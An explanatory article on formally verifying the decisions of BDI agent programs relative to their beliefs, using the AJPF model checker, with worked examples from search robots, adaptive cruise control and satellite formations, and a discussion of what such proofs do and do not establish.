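# Verifying an autonomous agent's decisions relative to its beliefs

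## What is a BDI agent program, and what does a model checker do with it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when to do it. Common examples are search robots, driverless cars, satellites and unmanned aircraft. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives four common reasons for building one: people cannot reach the place, it is too dangerous for them, the work is too long or repetitive, or the work requires faster reactions than a human has. In each case the system makes choices with nobody there to correct them, so its builders want better evidence than successful tests.

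Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a requirement its designers have stated in logic. No such proof is available for a complete robot in the open world, because nobody has an exact model of the world. For more than a decade, a group of computer scientists, mostly at British universities, has instead put the system's high-level choices into a small program that works with explicit statements about its situation and its aims. They then prove that this program always chooses correctly given those statements. The statements about its situation are called beliefs, and the proof holds even when a belief is false.

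### Where the choices sit

Many autonomous systems share a structure that Fisher and colleagues describe as three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, including sensors, motors and propulsion. The middle layer is continuous control, the software that keeps measuring the machine's state and adjusting its motion. The top layer is the rational agent, a program that makes the occasional large choices. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a given destination, and the agent acts only when the destination has to change or a fault occurs.

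The top two layers use different kinds of information. A satellite's control software works with readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent needs to know whether a thruster is broken. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) puts a fourth component between the two, the abstraction engine. It turns sensor data into percepts, which are short symbolic statements such as "thruster x is broken", and the agent holds each percept as a belief. The engine also translates the agent's commands. For example, it converts a command to change a fuel line into instructions for the software that works the valves.

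The agent in this design receives little information. To move into formation, for example, the satellite agent requests a route to the middle position. A separate component calculates the route and returns a name for it. The agent passes that name to the controller with the command to execute the route, and never examines the route itself.

An older way to build such a system is as a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which each state has equations for how quantities like speed and position change while the system is in it. The automaton combines physics and decisions, so a proof about it can cover the system's physical behaviour directly. Dennis and colleagues give up this advantage for practical reasons. The automatic tools handle only restricted classes of automata, mostly linear ones, in which every condition must be a conjunction of linear inequalities, so a single step of logical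 reasoning becomes a chain of artificial state changes. The tools also can't examine the decision-making states on their own, because what can happen in a state depends on the system's values when it enters that state. Modellers often respond by replacing the decision procedure with an arbitrary choice among its possible outcomes, but the tool then raises alarms about situations that the real procedure would have ruled out. Dennis and colleagues describe their method as complementary, since it examines the decisions in detail and abstracts from the physics.

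A separate agent is useful for more than proof. Engineers care about what ordinary software does and when. Fisher and colleagues add that with autonomous software they also need to know why it did one thing rather than another, for instance after an accident or when a regulator has to certify the system. Engineers can find the answer in a separate agent's explicit reasons. In many systems the agent also replaces a pilot or operator, so engineers can ask whether it chooses as a competent person would with the same information.

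The design allows machine learning in a limited role. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) reserve learned components for narrow functions such as classifying images, and leave executive decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, to the agent. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, describes the choice between symbolic and learned programs as a compromise, because symbolic programs are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

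### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

Most rational agents of this type follow the BDI model, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information, possibly incomplete or wrong, about itself, other agents and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently acting on. These psychological terms are a convenience, since each refers to a data structure in the running program that one can print out and read. For example, the verification tool that Dennis and colleagues use treats a goal as an intention exactly when the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it.

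Several programming languages implement the model, and most of them descend from AgentSpeak. One of these descendants, Gwendolen, is the language used in most of the verification work. A Gwendolen programmer mainly supplies initial beliefs and a set of plans. Each plan has the form *trigger : guard ← body*. The trigger is an event, typically the arrival of a new belief or a new goal. The guard lists conditions on the agent's beliefs, and sometimes its goals, that must hold before the plan can apply. The body lists what the agent should do.

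Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person under rubble. One of its plans reads:

```
+!leave : { ~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y) } <- +at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y);
```

The symbol `+!` marks the addition of a goal, so the trigger is a new goal of reaching a state in which the robot can leave the area. `B` means "the agent believes" and `~` means "not", so the guard holds when the agent does not believe it is at any square and believes some square is still unchecked. Capital letters are variables, and the language fills them in by matching them against the agent's beliefs. The body then adds the belief that the robot is at the chosen square and issues the command to move there, which the motor system carries out.

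In that body, the program records the belief that the robot is at the square before it sends the command to go there. The program adds this belief itself, so the belief stays in place even if the wheels jam.

Other plans respond to the same goal under different guards. If the robot believes that it is at a square and that a person is there, it records that it has found someone, which triggers a message to a second robot that lifts rubble. If it believes that every square is empty, it adds the belief that it can leave, and the goal lapses only then. The belief that a person is in the square has to come from a percept, not from the agent's own reasoning.

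A Gwendolen agent runs these plans in a repeating cycle. In each cycle, it takes in new percepts as beliefs, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan for it, and executes the next items in the plan's body. A complete agent can have just one plan. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) equips a four-wheeled inspection robot with such an agent for safety. When it receives the percept "too close", the agent commands the robot to stop and records the belief that the robot has stopped. Separate navigation software does all the driving.

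### Exploring every execution

A test runs a program once, on one set of inputs, while model checking determines whether a logical property holds in every possible execution of a system. It works from a description of the system that defines all those executions. Traditionally, this description is an abstract model that an engineer writes, so the program may not match it.

Program model checking removes that step by exploring the executions of the code itself. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs with a modified virtual machine, the software that runs them. Whenever more than one thing could happen next, the machine records that point, follows one branch to its end, then backtracks and follows another. The search can be complete only if the program has a finite number of states.

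Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, extends this tool to BDI agents. The interpreter for Gwendolen is a Java program, so AJPF can run an agent inside the interpreter on the modified virtual machine and inspect its beliefs, goals and intentions at every step. An engineer states the required property in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". AJPF adds operators for what the agent believes, intends and does. Java code stands in for the outside world and supplies the percepts. AJPF then either confirms that the property holds in every execution or returns a counterexample, which is an execution that violates it.

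Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used AJPF in this way on a simulated taxi. When a collision is unavoidable, their agent has to steer for the obstacle that will do the least damage to the vehicle. AJPF checked every combination of low, moderate and high damage among the surrounding obstacles, and would have returned a counterexample if the agent ever chose a more damaging obstacle than necessary.

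The search is feasible because it covers only the agent. A moving robot's positions and speeds form a vast, possibly infinite space, but the agent seldom bases a choice on an exact reading. Other components report whether a threshold has been reached, and the combinations of such yes-or-no statements can be enumerated. Program model checking is still slow, typically much slower than checking an abstract model. Checking a simple property of the satellite agent, with no thruster faults, took ten seconds on a laptop, though the search covered only 33 states. As Luckcuck and colleagues point out, all of this time is spent before deployment. The result applies to the same agent code that will later run on the robot.

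### Two plans and four cases

In another paper titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has two plans. One stops the robot if the agent believes there is an obstacle, and the other follows the path if the agent believes there is a path. Sensor processing can deliver two percepts, "obstacle" and "path", each either present or absent. The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop.

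Two percepts give four combinations, and so four executions to explore. The outcome depends on which plan takes priority when both apply.

| Percepts | If "stop" has priority | If "follow the path" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | Neither plan applies; property holds | Neither plan applies; property holds |
| Obstacle, no path | Agent tries to stop; property holds | Agent tries to stop; property holds |
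| No obstacle, path | Agent follows the path; property holds | Agent follows the path; property holds |
| Obstacle and path | Agent tries to stop; property holds | Agent follows the path; **property fails** |

In the first and third rows the property holds trivially, because it requires something only when the agent believes there is an obstacle, and in those rows the agent does not believe this. With the wrong priority the program still passes three cases out of four. A tester who tried an obstacle by itself and then a path by itself would see correct behaviour both times. A model checker must also visit the fourth case, where both percepts arrive, both plans apply, and the program sends the command to follow the path. It would return that execution as the counterexample.

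Dennis reports that mistakes like this, in which a programmer has not properly specified what should happen when several events coincide, are typical of the errors that the method finds. Dennis and colleagues had already tested the satellite program in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures at chosen moments, and on physical test satellites. Model checking then exposed gaps of this kind that neither kind of test had revealed. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned of a new thruster fault. In another, the agent received another fault report from a thruster it had fixed. The programmers had to add plans for these cases.

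Engineers still divide robot software this way, now on very small hardware. In *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms*, Halakou, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) put a BDI agent on a two-wheeled robot with 264 kilobytes of working memory and had it solve a maze of lines on the floor. They wrote the decisions in AgentSpeak and the sensing and motor functions in C and C++. The robot reached the goal in about 59 seconds and 287 reasoning cycles. On average, selecting a plan took 0.024 milliseconds and carrying out an intention took 197 milliseconds, most of it spent reading sensors and driving motors.

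The maze program also has a small version of the priority problem. At each junction the agent runs through a list of five plans in order: stop if it believes it has found the goal, turn left if there is a path to the left, go straight on if there is one ahead, turn right if there is one to the right, and otherwise turn round. This order makes the robot follow the left-hand rule. If the programmers had put the left turn above the stop, the robot would fail only at a goal with a line leading off to the left, where it would turn instead of stopping. Halakou and colleagues ran and timed the robot in one maze but did not model-check the program.

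## What is proved when a decision is verified relative to beliefs?

Dennis's robot with two plans had to satisfy the property that if it believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. A robot that drives into a wall its camera has missed still satisfies this property, because the property depends on what the robot believes, not on whether an obstacle is there. The method's developers chose this form deliberately.

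Verification more often aims at properties of the world itself. Engineers write these world properties in temporal logic, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". A safety requirement has the form □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), and a liveness requirement has the form ◇good (something good eventually happens). Dennis and colleagues turn these into belief-relative properties by inserting the operator B, "the agent believes", so safety becomes □B¬bad and liveness becomes ◇B good. Checking □¬bad requires a model of everything that could cause the bad event, while checking □B¬bad requires only the agent's program and the percepts that the program can receive.

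Verification relative to beliefs also covers what the agent intends. Fisher and colleagues give the rule B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ, where I stands for "the agent intends". If the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. An agent that obeys this rule can still cause a disaster if it does not believe the disaster will follow.

### The language of the properties

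According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant attempt to model-check BDI programs translated a variant of AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. AJPF instead runs the agent program itself. The MCAPL framework consists of AJPF and a toolkit for writing interpreters of agent languages. The same property language, which has five special operators, is used for all of these agent languages.

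| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from what the agent currently holds, by the inference rules of its own programming language |
| G f | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f | f is among the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | the last action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment where the agent is running |

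All of these except P also include an agent's name, which matters only when there are several agents. Formulas combine through "or", "not" and two temporal operators. φ U ψ ("until") requires ψ to become true at some point and φ to hold until then. φ R ψ ("release") requires ψ to hold up to and including the moment when φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does. □ and ◇ are shorthand for special cases of these two operators. For example, ◇ψ means "true U ψ". Fernandes and colleagues describe a version of the language that also has an operator ID, for the intention to take a particular action.

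The words "follows from" in the first row matter. The search robot's program contains a rule that the whole area is empty if there is no square that the robot does not believe to be empty. No sensor ever reports that the area is empty. The robot believes it as soon as it has recorded the last square as empty, and B area_empty becomes true at that moment. For this robot Dennis and colleagues verified

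□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)),

which means that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Someone may be lying under rubble in a square that the robot has already ruled out. That has no effect on the truth of B area_empty, so it has no effect on the proof either. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which applies AJPF to agents that also reason about the organisation they belong to, likewise defines the truth of B through the agent's mental state.

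The language is also quite restricted. In every row of the table, f has to be a single atomic fact with no variables, such as at(0,2). To state that the robot will eventually believe it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid, Dennis and colleagues have to write nine separate clauses. The language also cannot express probabilities or deadlines. Fisher told Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that he would like to verify, for example, that when somebody asks the robot something, there is at least an 80% probability that it believes it has received a request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. He added that researchers had not yet studied logics that combine all of these ingredients in much detail.

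### Believing "safe" and not believing "unsafe"

Three claims are easily confused. The formula □¬bad requires that nothing bad ever happens in the world. The formula □B¬bad requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening, while □¬B bad requires only that the agent never believes that something bad is happening. The table shows which of the three conditions hold at a single moment when "bad" means that a car is too close to the one in front.

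| Situation | ¬bad | B¬bad | ¬B bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance safe, agent believes it safe | holds | holds | holds |
| Distance safe, agent believes it too short | holds | fails | fails |
| Distance too short, agent believes it too short | fails | fails | fails |
| Distance too short, agent believes it safe | fails | holds | holds |
| Distance too short, agent has no belief about it | fails | fails | holds |

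The last row shows how the two belief conditions differ. An agent with no working sensors and an empty belief base never believes that anything bad is happening, so it satisfies □¬B bad for any choice of bad. It does not satisfy □B¬bad, because it has no beliefs.

Dennis and colleagues write □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad happens, but they explain it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Those words describe □¬B bad, the condition that the blind agent meets. The slip is natural because "doesn't believe it's dangerous" often means "believes it's safe" in English. In the logic, an agent that never has a belief either way satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad.

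In AJPF, B applies only to atomic facts, so an engineer can't write □B¬bad. The engineer must either introduce a positive fact, such as "safe", and require the agent to believe it, or put the negation outside B and require the agent not to believe "unsafe". AJPF treats ¬B unsafe as true when it can't derive "unsafe" from what the agent holds. Gwendolen treats ~B in a plan's guard the same way. This is the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the program can't derive counts as not believed.

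Neither choice is right everywhere, and the rules that Fisher and colleagues verified for an unmanned aircraft show both. They took three provisions from the Rules of the Air, the British regulations for pilots, and translated them into AJPF's language. One forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission:

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven).

Here the agent needs a positive belief. If its radio has failed and no clearance has arrived, it may not taxi. Another provision requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless somebody has told it otherwise:

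□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)).

The default applies whenever the agent does not believe it has been instructed otherwise, so an agent that has received no instruction must keep to it, as the regulation intends. If the rule instead required the agent to believe that no contrary instruction exists, it would not bind an aircraft with a dead radio, which could then turn right. The end of the formula is weaker because it requires only that the agent does not believe it is heading right. An aircraft that has lost all information about its direction therefore complies whichever way it turns.

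### Belief and knowledge

Logicians had a theory of belief for such agents before there were tools to check them. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the standard logic of BDI agents in the 1990s, and Fisher and colleagues describe its belief component as the modal logic KD45. Each character in that name stands for an axiom:

- K: B(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ (Bφ ⇒ Bψ). The agent believes what follows from its beliefs.
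- D: Bφ ⇒ ¬B¬φ. The agent does not believe a statement and its negation together.
- 4: Bφ ⇒ BBφ. If the agent believes something, it believes that it does.
- 5: ¬Bφ ⇒ B¬Bφ. If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not.

The list leaves out axiom T, Bφ ⇒ φ, under which whatever the agent believes is true. Replacing D with T turns the logic of belief into the usual logic of knowledge. With T, a proof of □B¬bad would imply □¬bad, with no need to examine the sensors. The proof implies nothing about the world without T, but leaving T out is correct because a program cannot make its own inputs true.

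AJPF's operator B is much simpler than KD45. It looks up a belief, using whatever inference the programming language supplies. All four KD45 axioms put a compound formula inside a B, which AJPF's grammar forbids, so an engineer cannot state them there. AJPF therefore does not guarantee that beliefs are consistent. In KD45 an agent that believes ¬bad cannot also believe bad, which makes □B¬bad strictly the stronger of the two belief conditions. In AJPF "safe" and "unsafe" are two unrelated names, and an agent may believe both unless its programmer has prevented it. The agent also need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs. If the programmer deleted the search robot's rule about the empty area, the robot could believe that each of the nine squares was empty without believing that the area was. Dennis and colleagues hoped to extend the operators to a full logic later and to add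 one for knowledge.

AJPF's closest formula to the missing axiom is □(B f ⇒ P(f)), which means that whatever the agent believes is also a percept that holds in its environment. During model checking, that environment is a Java stand-in for the outside world, so the formula only compares one data structure in the computer with another. It can expose a programming fault in which the agent keeps a belief after the percept behind it has gone. But if a faulty sensor on the deployed car reports a safe distance when there is none, the percept is present and the agent believes it, so the formula is true even though the car is closing on a lorry.

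### A cruise control that accelerates only when it believes this safe

Dennis and colleagues apply the method to a car with adaptive cruise control, which must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Other researchers had already used a theorem prover to prove that a certain formula for the safe distance rules out collisions. The agent does not calculate this formula, and the proof about the agent assumes that another component has done so correctly. The agent can receive four percepts: that the distance is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is pressing the accelerator, and that the driver is pressing the brake. It starts with the goal of driving at the speed limit.

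Under one belief rule, the agent can accelerate on its own initiative only when it believes that the distance is safe and does not believe that the driver is using either pedal.

| Event | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of reaching the speed limit | believes it can accelerate | accelerate, then wait |
| Goal of reaching the speed limit | does not believe it can accelerate | suspend until it does |
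| Reaches the speed limit | believes it can accelerate | maintain speed |
| Drops below the speed limit | does not already have the goal | adopt the goal again |
| Loses the belief "safe" | does not believe the driver is braking | brake |
| Driver presses the accelerator | believes "safe", does not believe the driver is braking | accelerate |
| Driver presses the brake | none further | brake |

The driver can override the agent, but only in one direction. If the driver presses the accelerator when the agent does not believe the distance is safe, no plan passes the command on. If percepts report both pedals at once, which a broken sensor might do, the agent brakes. The verified property is

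□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe),

that is, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. One can nearly see this by reading the program. Only two plans accelerate. One requires the belief "safe" outright, and the other requires it through the belief rule. AJPF confirms it for the running program, with the percepts arriving in different combinations and several plans competing to run.

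If the blind agent runs this program in a moving car, it receives no percepts and never believes that it can accelerate, so it waits and the property holds. It never brakes either, because the plan for braking responds to the loss of the belief "safe", which the agent never had. The car keeps moving at whatever speed its lower-level controls maintain. The property does not rule this out because it covers only acceleration. To catch the fault, an engineer would have to add a requirement about braking that the blind agent fails, for instance that whenever the agent does not believe "safe" it eventually brakes.

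Suppose the programmer had used a percept "too close" instead of "safe", and had let the agent accelerate whenever it did not believe "too close". The corresponding property, □(A accelerate ⇒ ¬B too_close), would also hold, and AJPF would confirm it. The two programs behave alike as long as the distance sensor works. If the sensor fails from the start, the original car does not speed up, but the altered one accelerates to the speed limit behind a lorry it has no information about. For both programs, there is a proof that the agent never accelerates when it believes this is dangerous.

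In another version, the agent can change lanes. It follows the British Highway Code, keeping to the left lane and overtaking on the right. Dennis and colleagues proved that it moves right only if it believes that the right is safe, and likewise for the left. In these plans, the command to change lane is not the first step after the guard, so another intention could in principle run between the two. The program prevents this by locking the lane-change intention until it has sent the command.

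### Trying, and believing that one has succeeded

An agent that never acts satisfies any property of the form "it acts only if it believes this is safe". Engineers need liveness properties to rule out such agents. These are harder to prove relative to beliefs than replacing ◇good with ◇B good suggests, because beliefs about success mostly come from percepts, which the agent does not control.

Fisher and colleagues cannot prove that a satellite always believes it is on its required path (□B on_path). The satellite may drift, and proving that it never believes it has drifted would require an impossibly strong assumption about its surroundings. They can prove that if the satellite believes it is off the path, it eventually forms the intention to return. The same difficulty arises with the rubble-lifting robot that works with the search robot. One version keeps lifting until its sensors report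 that the person is clear. Nobody can prove that this report will ever come, so Dennis and colleagues prove that once the robot believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes that they are free.

When the program itself adds the belief that the agent has succeeded, ◇B good is easy to prove but establishes little about whether the agent did succeed. To introduce agent languages, Fisher and colleagues write a plan for an agent that wants to eat. The agent goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, sends the command to eat, and adds the belief that it has eaten. Once it completes that plan, "eventually it believes it has eaten" is true, whether or not it ate anything.

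### Why stop at beliefs?

Fisher and colleagues' practical reason for verifying decisions relative to beliefs is that we lack an exact model of the world, so the effects of any action are uncertain. Dennis and colleagues add that detailed models tend to bury assumptions about how the world behaves deep inside executable code, where the users of the result, and sometimes the modellers, no longer notice them. A guarantee that the system will avoid collisions then depends on conditions that are hard to extract. A proof relative to beliefs establishes less, and anyone who wants to use it to draw conclusions about the world has to write down the missing assumptions. Feasibility is another reason to limit what is proved. Fisher told Muehlhauser that the intention is to keep the agent as small as possible, because proof methods scale poorly and verifying a very large agent would probably be infeasible.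 Whether a machine is excused for a sensible choice based on false information is a separate, ethical question.

The obvious objection is that people on the road care that nothing bad happens (□¬bad), and the method proves something else because it is easier to prove. I can't see that any refinement of the logic answers this, and Fisher and colleagues do not claim one does. They state that their guarantees are about the system's decisions and not its overall effects, and they divide correctness into two questions: whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their proofs address only the first. The objection is stronger for properties of the form □¬B bad, which require only that the agent never believes something bad is happening, since an engineer could make such a property easier to satisfy by removing a sensor. AJPF would not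 flag this, so whoever reviews the proof has to read the formula and ask what an agent with no information would do.

Even so, the proofs catch faults that aren't caused by false beliefs. Fisher and colleagues tried and failed to verify that, under suitable conditions, their satellite would always eventually get onto its path. If a message told the satellite to move to a different position while it was still correcting a thruster fault and planning its way back, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once. This could happen even if all the satellite's beliefs were true.

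## How does the check cover every belief the agent might receive?

The satellite tried to move to two places at once only when a message reached it at the wrong moment. To find such a fault, AJPF has to run the agent through every order in which information could arrive, and that information comes from outside the program. Because AJPF can check only Java, engineers replace the real sensors and the software that links a robot's components with a verification environment, which is Java code that stands in for the outside world. Without one, the agent would never receive a percept, and Dennis and colleagues could have checked their search robot only in the case where it never sees anybody.

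### Supplying every combination

The engineer starts by listing every percept the agent could receive. This is fairly easy because all sensor information passes through the abstraction engine, whose code names each percept it can deliver. In the cruise control example, the code names the four percepts described earlier. If the agent also receives messages, the engineer finds the possible messages in the programs of the agents that send them.

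The environment then makes a new selection from the list each time the agent acts. In outline, for the cruise control:

```
each time the agent acts:
    S = empty set
    for each p in {safe, at_speed_limit, driver_brakes, driver_accelerates}:
        if random_boolean(): add p to S
    give S to the agent as its percepts
```

In an ordinary run, each call to `random_boolean()` returns one value, so the loop produces one of 16 possible sets. On the modified virtual machine that AJPF uses, each call is a branching point, and the checker explores what follows from both values. It therefore examines all 16 sets instead of sampling them, including any that might occur only once in a million journeys.

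With sixteen possible sets of beliefs at each action, there are 256 sequences after two actions and more than a trillion after ten. The checker doesn't have to follow them all separately, because many leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and intentions. When a branch reaches a state the checker has already explored, the checker can stop there, so a finite search can cover journeys of any length.

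The result holds for false percepts because nothing in the environment used for checking makes a percept true or false. Suppose the distance sensor on a real car reports "safe" when a lorry is just ahead. The agent receives the set {safe}, which it also received during checking from an environment that contained no lorry and no road. The agent's program runs the same way in both cases, so whatever AJPF proved about its choices is also true on the road.

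Let P be the list of possible percepts. An execution of the agent depends only on choices inside the program and on the sequence of sets S₀, S₁, S₂, … that the agent receives, where each Sᵢ is a subset of P. AJPF branches on both, and shows that a property φ holds for every such sequence. Any journey the car makes, with working sensors or broken ones, produces one of these sequences, so φ holds on that journey. The argument requires φ to be belief-relative, because the environment has no facts against which to check a world property. It also requires that the agent never receives anything outside P, and that its percepts change only when it acts.

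Many of the sequences could never occur. The environment may report that the car is at the speed limit, then that it isn't, then that it is again, whatever the agent does. Engineers call this an over-approximation because it includes all the real behaviour and more. It can't make the check miss a fault, but it can cause a false alarm about a situation that physics rules out. Dennis and colleagues doubt that all such alarms are false, since a malfunctioning sensor could report both pedals pressed at once.

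Over-approximation affects liveness properties most, because the environment can fail to supply any given percept forever. A satellite that requests a route may never receive one, and AJPF would report that execution as a counterexample to "eventually the satellite believes it is in position".

### What the environment leaves out

In these studies, people listed the percepts by hand. Dennis and colleagues hope to automate this so that nobody overlooks an input. If a percept is missing from the list, AJPF searches fewer executions without reporting an error, so a property may pass only because the search left out an execution that violates it.

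A property can hold only because the verification environment never delivers a relevant percept, as could happen with the inspection robot of Benjumea and colleagues. On the real robot, the Java code that processes laser readings delivers the percept "too close" when an obstacle is within five centimetres. The property checked in AJPF was that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. Benjumea and colleagues print a fragment of their verification environment, in which a method randomly chooses whether to deliver the percept "stopped" but never delivers "too close". If that method were the only source of percepts, the agent would never believe it was too close, so the property would hold in every execution, even for an agent with no plans. The full environment may well supply the missing percept, and the agent's one plan is short enough to see that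 it would satisfy the property. But AJPF would report that the property holds whether or not the percept was missing. An engineer can guard against this by also trying to prove in AJPF that the agent *never* believes it is too close. That proof should fail, and if it succeeds, the percept is missing from those the environment can deliver.

Dennis and colleagues took the possible messages from the code of their own satellites, so their results also do not cover messages from unknown agents or messages corrupted in transit. They state that they did not consider malicious agents that send conflicting messages.

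The environment also leaves out changes that happen while the agent is reasoning. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous and let percepts change only when the agent takes an action, such as requesting a calculation. Suppose an agent checks that the next lane is clear, spends three reasoning cycles updating its beliefs, and then sends the command to move over. On a real road, a car could draw level during those three cycles, but the checker never explores how the program would respond, because the verification environment keeps the lane clear until the agent has sent its command.

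Finally, many percepts have parameters, and the engineer must choose which values to try. For example, a satellite can be close to the middle, left or top right of a formation. Sometimes one value can safely stand for all the others. Nobody can list in advance the names that the satellite's planner gives to its routes, but the agent never examines them, so Dennis and colleagues used the single placeholder "plan". This would become unsafe if a programmer added a guard that compared two route names.

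### Unstructured and structured abstractions

Dennis uses the term "unstructured abstraction" of the world for an environment that may deliver any combination of the listed percepts in any order. It includes no assumptions about what the agent's actions achieve or which percepts can occur together. A structured abstraction excludes some possibilities. For the cruise control, an engineer might decide that no driver presses the brake and the accelerator at the same time, which removes four of the 16 sets of percepts. If the engineer also assumes that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, ten sets remain.

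An unstructured abstraction takes more computing time to check. The number of possible sets of percepts doubles with each new percept, and the number of states the checker must visit can grow just as quickly, a problem known as state explosion. A structured abstraction takes less time (the two assumptions about the driver cut Dennis's checking time to about a quarter), but the proof depends on those assumptions about the world.

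Dennis removed the restriction that stops the driver from accelerating when the agent does not believe "safe". She then checked the altered cruise control against the property that, once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The altered program violated this property in the unstructured environment but satisfied it in the structured one, because no driver there ever accelerated unsafely. A programmer who used only the structured environment would have proved the property for a program that violates it when a driver accelerates unsafely. The assumption that drivers never do so therefore has to be checked on the real road, and a run-time monitor can do that.

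Assumptions can go into the property instead of the environment. For the satellite that never receives a route, Dennis and colleagues checked a formula of the form "if every request for a route eventually succeeds, then the satellite eventually believes it is in position". The environment still generates the executions in which a request fails, but these satisfy the formula automatically because its "if" part is false. Anyone who reads the theorem can see the assumption, whereas an exclusion in the environment may be visible only in its Java code. However, putting the assumption in the property does not shrink the search. AJPF converts each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether an execution is still consistent with the formula, and explores it together with the program. Each added assumption makes the formula longer and the automaton bigger.

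### The satellite study

All of these choices appear in the work of Dennis and colleagues on satellites in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is within range of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it has to handle many faults without help. Each satellite in the study moved to an assigned place in a formation, using thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines. If a line ruptured, the agent could detect the drop in pressure and switch to the other line. The programmers had not written the code with verification in mind.

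The abstraction engine could deliver four types of percept: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, which bank and fuel line a thruster is using, and that a route to a position is available. The position has eight possible values, including "none", and the thruster has three. Even without the bank, which these examples did not use, that makes 25 separate statements and about 33.5 million possible sets of them at every action. Dennis and colleagues therefore restricted the values for each property and published the restrictions beside the results. The table gives a selection of these results, all from runs on a dual-core laptop. A "state" here combines a state of the program with a state of the formula's automaton.

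| What AJPF checked | Percepts or messages supplied | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults: if routes arrive and work, it eventually believes it is holding the middle position | close to the middle; route to the middle | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may fail: if routes arrive, it eventually believes it is holding position or believes a thruster is broken | the same, plus "broken" and the fuel line in use for x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
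| One satellite, only x may fail: if routes and repairs also work, it eventually believes it is holding position | the same, but for x only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Follower: it reports that it is holding position only if it believes so | close to the middle; route to the middle; orders to form or drop a line | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader: if all four satellites respond, it eventually believes they form a line | "holding position" from each of the four | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
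| Leader: if all four respond, whenever it believes they form a square, it eventually believes they form a line | "holding position" from each of the four | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Between the first row and the second, the list grows from two percepts to eight, so the number of possible sets grows from four to 256. The time needed depends on how long each state takes to generate as well as on the number of states. AJPF processed about 3.5 states a second in the second row but fewer than one a second in the last. Dennis and colleagues explain that some states take much longer because the agent has to do a lot of logical inference to reach them.

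They had to reduce the case in the third row, which was meant to prove that the satellite recovers from thruster faults. The proof requires two extra assumptions for each thruster: that switching fuel lines eventually makes the agent believe the thruster is working, and that no fault forces the agent to abandon the manoeuvre. With these assumptions for all three thrusters, the formula's automaton became too large to construct in a reasonable time. They therefore kept the assumptions for thruster x alone and never sent the agent a report that y or z had broken.

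The second row does not fill this gap, because although all three thrusters may fail there, the property is satisfied as soon as the agent believes that one of them has. Neither result covers the case where y breaks while the agent is still repairing x. This does not violate the program's specification, which was only to correct a single broken fuel line, but it means the largest check in the study has the weakest requirement for what the agent does after a fault.

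The environment's behaviour also explains why the study exposed missing plans that simulation and physical tests had not. The "gremlin" in the simulation inserted failures at points somebody had chosen. The verification environment had no schedule, so it could report a thruster as broken again at the very next action after the repair, or report a new fault after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. A structured abstraction in which a repaired thruster stays repaired would have looked reasonable, but it would have hidden the case in which a thruster broke twice.

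For the formations, Dennis and colleagues checked the leader and a follower separately, each with random incoming messages, because a search over several programs at once is much larger. To save time, they left thruster failure out of these checks.

### Faster checkers, 2024 to 2026

Dennis and colleagues named the slowness of the checker, AJPF, as their most urgent problem. AJPF executes the interpreter's real Java code to generate each new state, and it repeats the whole search for every property. *Model Checking of vGOAL* cites an older comparison in which one property took nine hours in AJPF and 65 seconds in SPIN, which works on a translated model of the agent. Some researchers have tried running the agent once in AJPF to generate a model, then passing that model to a faster checker. According to the same paper, the largest example in that work had only 408 states.

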